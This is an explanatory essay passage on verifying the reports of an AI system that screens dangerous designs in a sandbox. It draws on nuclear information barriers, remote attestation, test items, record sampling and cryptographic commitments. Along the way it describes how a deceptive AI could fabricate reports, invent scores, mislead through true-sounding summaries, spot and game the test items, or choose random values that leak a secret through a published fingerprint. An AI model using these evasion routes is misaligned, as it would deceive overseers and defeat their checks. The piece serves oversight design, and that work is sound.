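Arms inspectors have worked on a harder version of this problem since the 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals how the warhead is built. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a sealed box containing a radiation detector and a simple computer. The computer checks the measurement against agreed criteria, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and turns on a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such equipment between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

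If the box works as intended, each measurement reveals one bit. The criteria have to stay fixed, because an inspector who could vary the minimum mass could soon find the true mass by repeatedly halving the range.

Neither side has much reason to believe that the box works as intended. The host country has to trust that it doesn't store the full measurement or leak it, perhaps through tiny delays before the light comes on, while the inspector has to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show green for an empty container. Each would like to be the last to examine the box before the measurement, but only one can be. Afterwards, the inspector can't take the box home and open it, because it may still hold the secret.

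One solution is to build several identical boxes. If the host supplies ten, the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine, which have never been near a warhead, to a laboratory to dismantle. A host who rigs one box has a 10% chance that the inspector will use it, and rigging two always leaves at least one for the laboratory to find. The researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser have also built a prototype around a 1970s processor, which is simple enough for both sides to inspect and whose makers could hardly have foreseen this use.

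Even an accurate green light shows only that the object meets the criteria, which a suitable piece of plutonium would also meet.

The weekly flag on the 1,024 designs is an information barrier in software. The sandbox's owner wants to be sure that it reveals only one bit, and the overseers want to be sure that it isn't fixed at "no". Both can read the program's source code, but the overseers can't see whether the sandbox runs that program or another one.

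### What trusted hardware attests

Some processors can answer that question through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When a program starts in the protected part of the chip, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it.
3. The overseers send a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
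4. The overseers check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they reviewed.

If everything matches, the overseers know which program is running, but not whether the program is correct or its inputs are true. Google's checking program for its secret quantum circuits ran exactly as published and still accepted a forged result. Similarly, if an AI system invents the danger scores, the approved program will still average them.

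Attestation helps even less with the written paragraph. It can show that a particular model wrote the paragraph from a particular file, with particular instructions, and that nobody edited it afterwards. But the same model can write an accurate summary one week and a misleading one the next, or hint at the dangerous design, and the attestation would be equally valid each time.

The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which a person with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract an Intel processor's attestation keys and use them to forge its attestations. In a sandbox, the people with physical access work for the organisation the overseers are supposed to check. The overseers would need seals, cameras or a machine on somebody else's premises before they could rely on the signature.

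### Less leakage, less evidence

A report is evidence of honest work only if a dishonest system would have trouble producing it. Suppose this week's report reads "384 designs screened, average score 3, dangerous design not yet found". A system that had screened nothing could send the same words. The short format protects the secret well, but it gives overseers almost no reason to believe the report. A full log with measurements and false starts would be much harder to fake, but it would also identify the dangerous design.

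Overseers can get some evidence of the system's diligence without learning anything about the secret. For example, they could add 20 designs whose danger they already know and require the system to classify each one as high or low. The answers would reveal nothing about the other 1,024 designs, and a system that guessed would get all 20 right about once in a million tries. The artificial nuclear prompts worked in much the same way.

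The weakness is that a system may recognise the test designs, work hard on those and neglect the rest. METR raised a similar worry about the tests in Anthropic's sabotage report. Test designs also can't confirm, however many are used, that the flag for the real design is correct. Someone has to look at the real records to confirm that.

### Who looks, at how much, and when

The most direct remedy is a cleared reviewer who sees everything. Only such a reviewer can notice when a summary misleads by leaving out the important result, even though every sentence in it is true. UK Biobank's committee had no such reviewer, so it relied on accounts from the hospitals involved, which it could not independently verify, and on activity logs that may be incomplete.

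Each reviewer is also one more person who knows the hazard, and the reviewer's conclusion is another output. If the reviewer can answer only "accurate", "misleading" or "unable to tell", the answer carries at most 1.6 bits. The overseers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the summary, so it matters who appoints and pays the reviewer. They also lose detail that would help them correct a problem, since they may learn that the summary is misleading but not how.

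A second remedy is for the overseers to open a random sample of the 1,024 screening records in full. The table gives their chance of finding at least one false record, and the chance that the expert who can test 32 designs finds the dangerous one after seeing the same sample.

| Records opened | Finds a false record if 51 (5%) are false | Finds it if only one is false | Expert finds the dangerous design |
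|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 4.1% |
| 60 | 96% | 6% | 9.0% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 20% | 22.7% |

A sample of sixty records is enough to expose widespread fabrication with a moderate loss of secrecy. Sampling is poor at finding a single false record, though, and the most important record to check is the one for the dangerous design. The owner can't safely exclude that design from sampling, because a deceptive system could put its false records in the same exempt category. Sampling also fails to protect a secret that appears in many records. If 400 of 1,000 runs contain the shortcut, a random sample of ten will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

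The project uses a commitment to prevent anyone from rewriting the records after the sample is drawn. When the week's work ends, software calculates a fingerprint of each record, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains, which the project publishes. A reviewer who later opens a record needs only ten other fingerprints, one for each round of pairing, to confirm that it belongs to the published set. Any change to the record would alter the final fingerprint.

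The software has to add a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, a reader could fingerprint every possible entry and see which one matches. The AI system must not choose these numbers, because it could try about a thousand of them until the first ten bits of the published fingerprint matched the number of the dangerous design. A separate program should pick them after the system has finished its records.

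A commitment proves that a record hasn't changed, but it doesn't prove that the record was true when the system wrote it. Commitments are most useful for information that only needs to stay secret temporarily. For example, a company can publish a fingerprint of its report on a software flaw now and release the report once users have installed the fix. Everyone can then see what the company knew and when. If AI developers released each redacted document with a fingerprint of the unredacted version, which California law requires them to keep, an investigator could confirm that they hadn't altered it.

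The number of the dangerous design will always be sensitive, so nobody can open that record to the public. The overseers could instead combine the three remedies. Each week the project commits to its records and the overseers draw 60 at random. A cleared reviewer opens those records and the one behind the flag inside the sandbox, and reports only whether they match the summary. The expert who obtains the overseers' files then learns one more yes/no answer instead of the contents of 60 records. The reviewer still learns the secret, and the overseers have to decide whether to rely on one person's word or clear a second reviewer.
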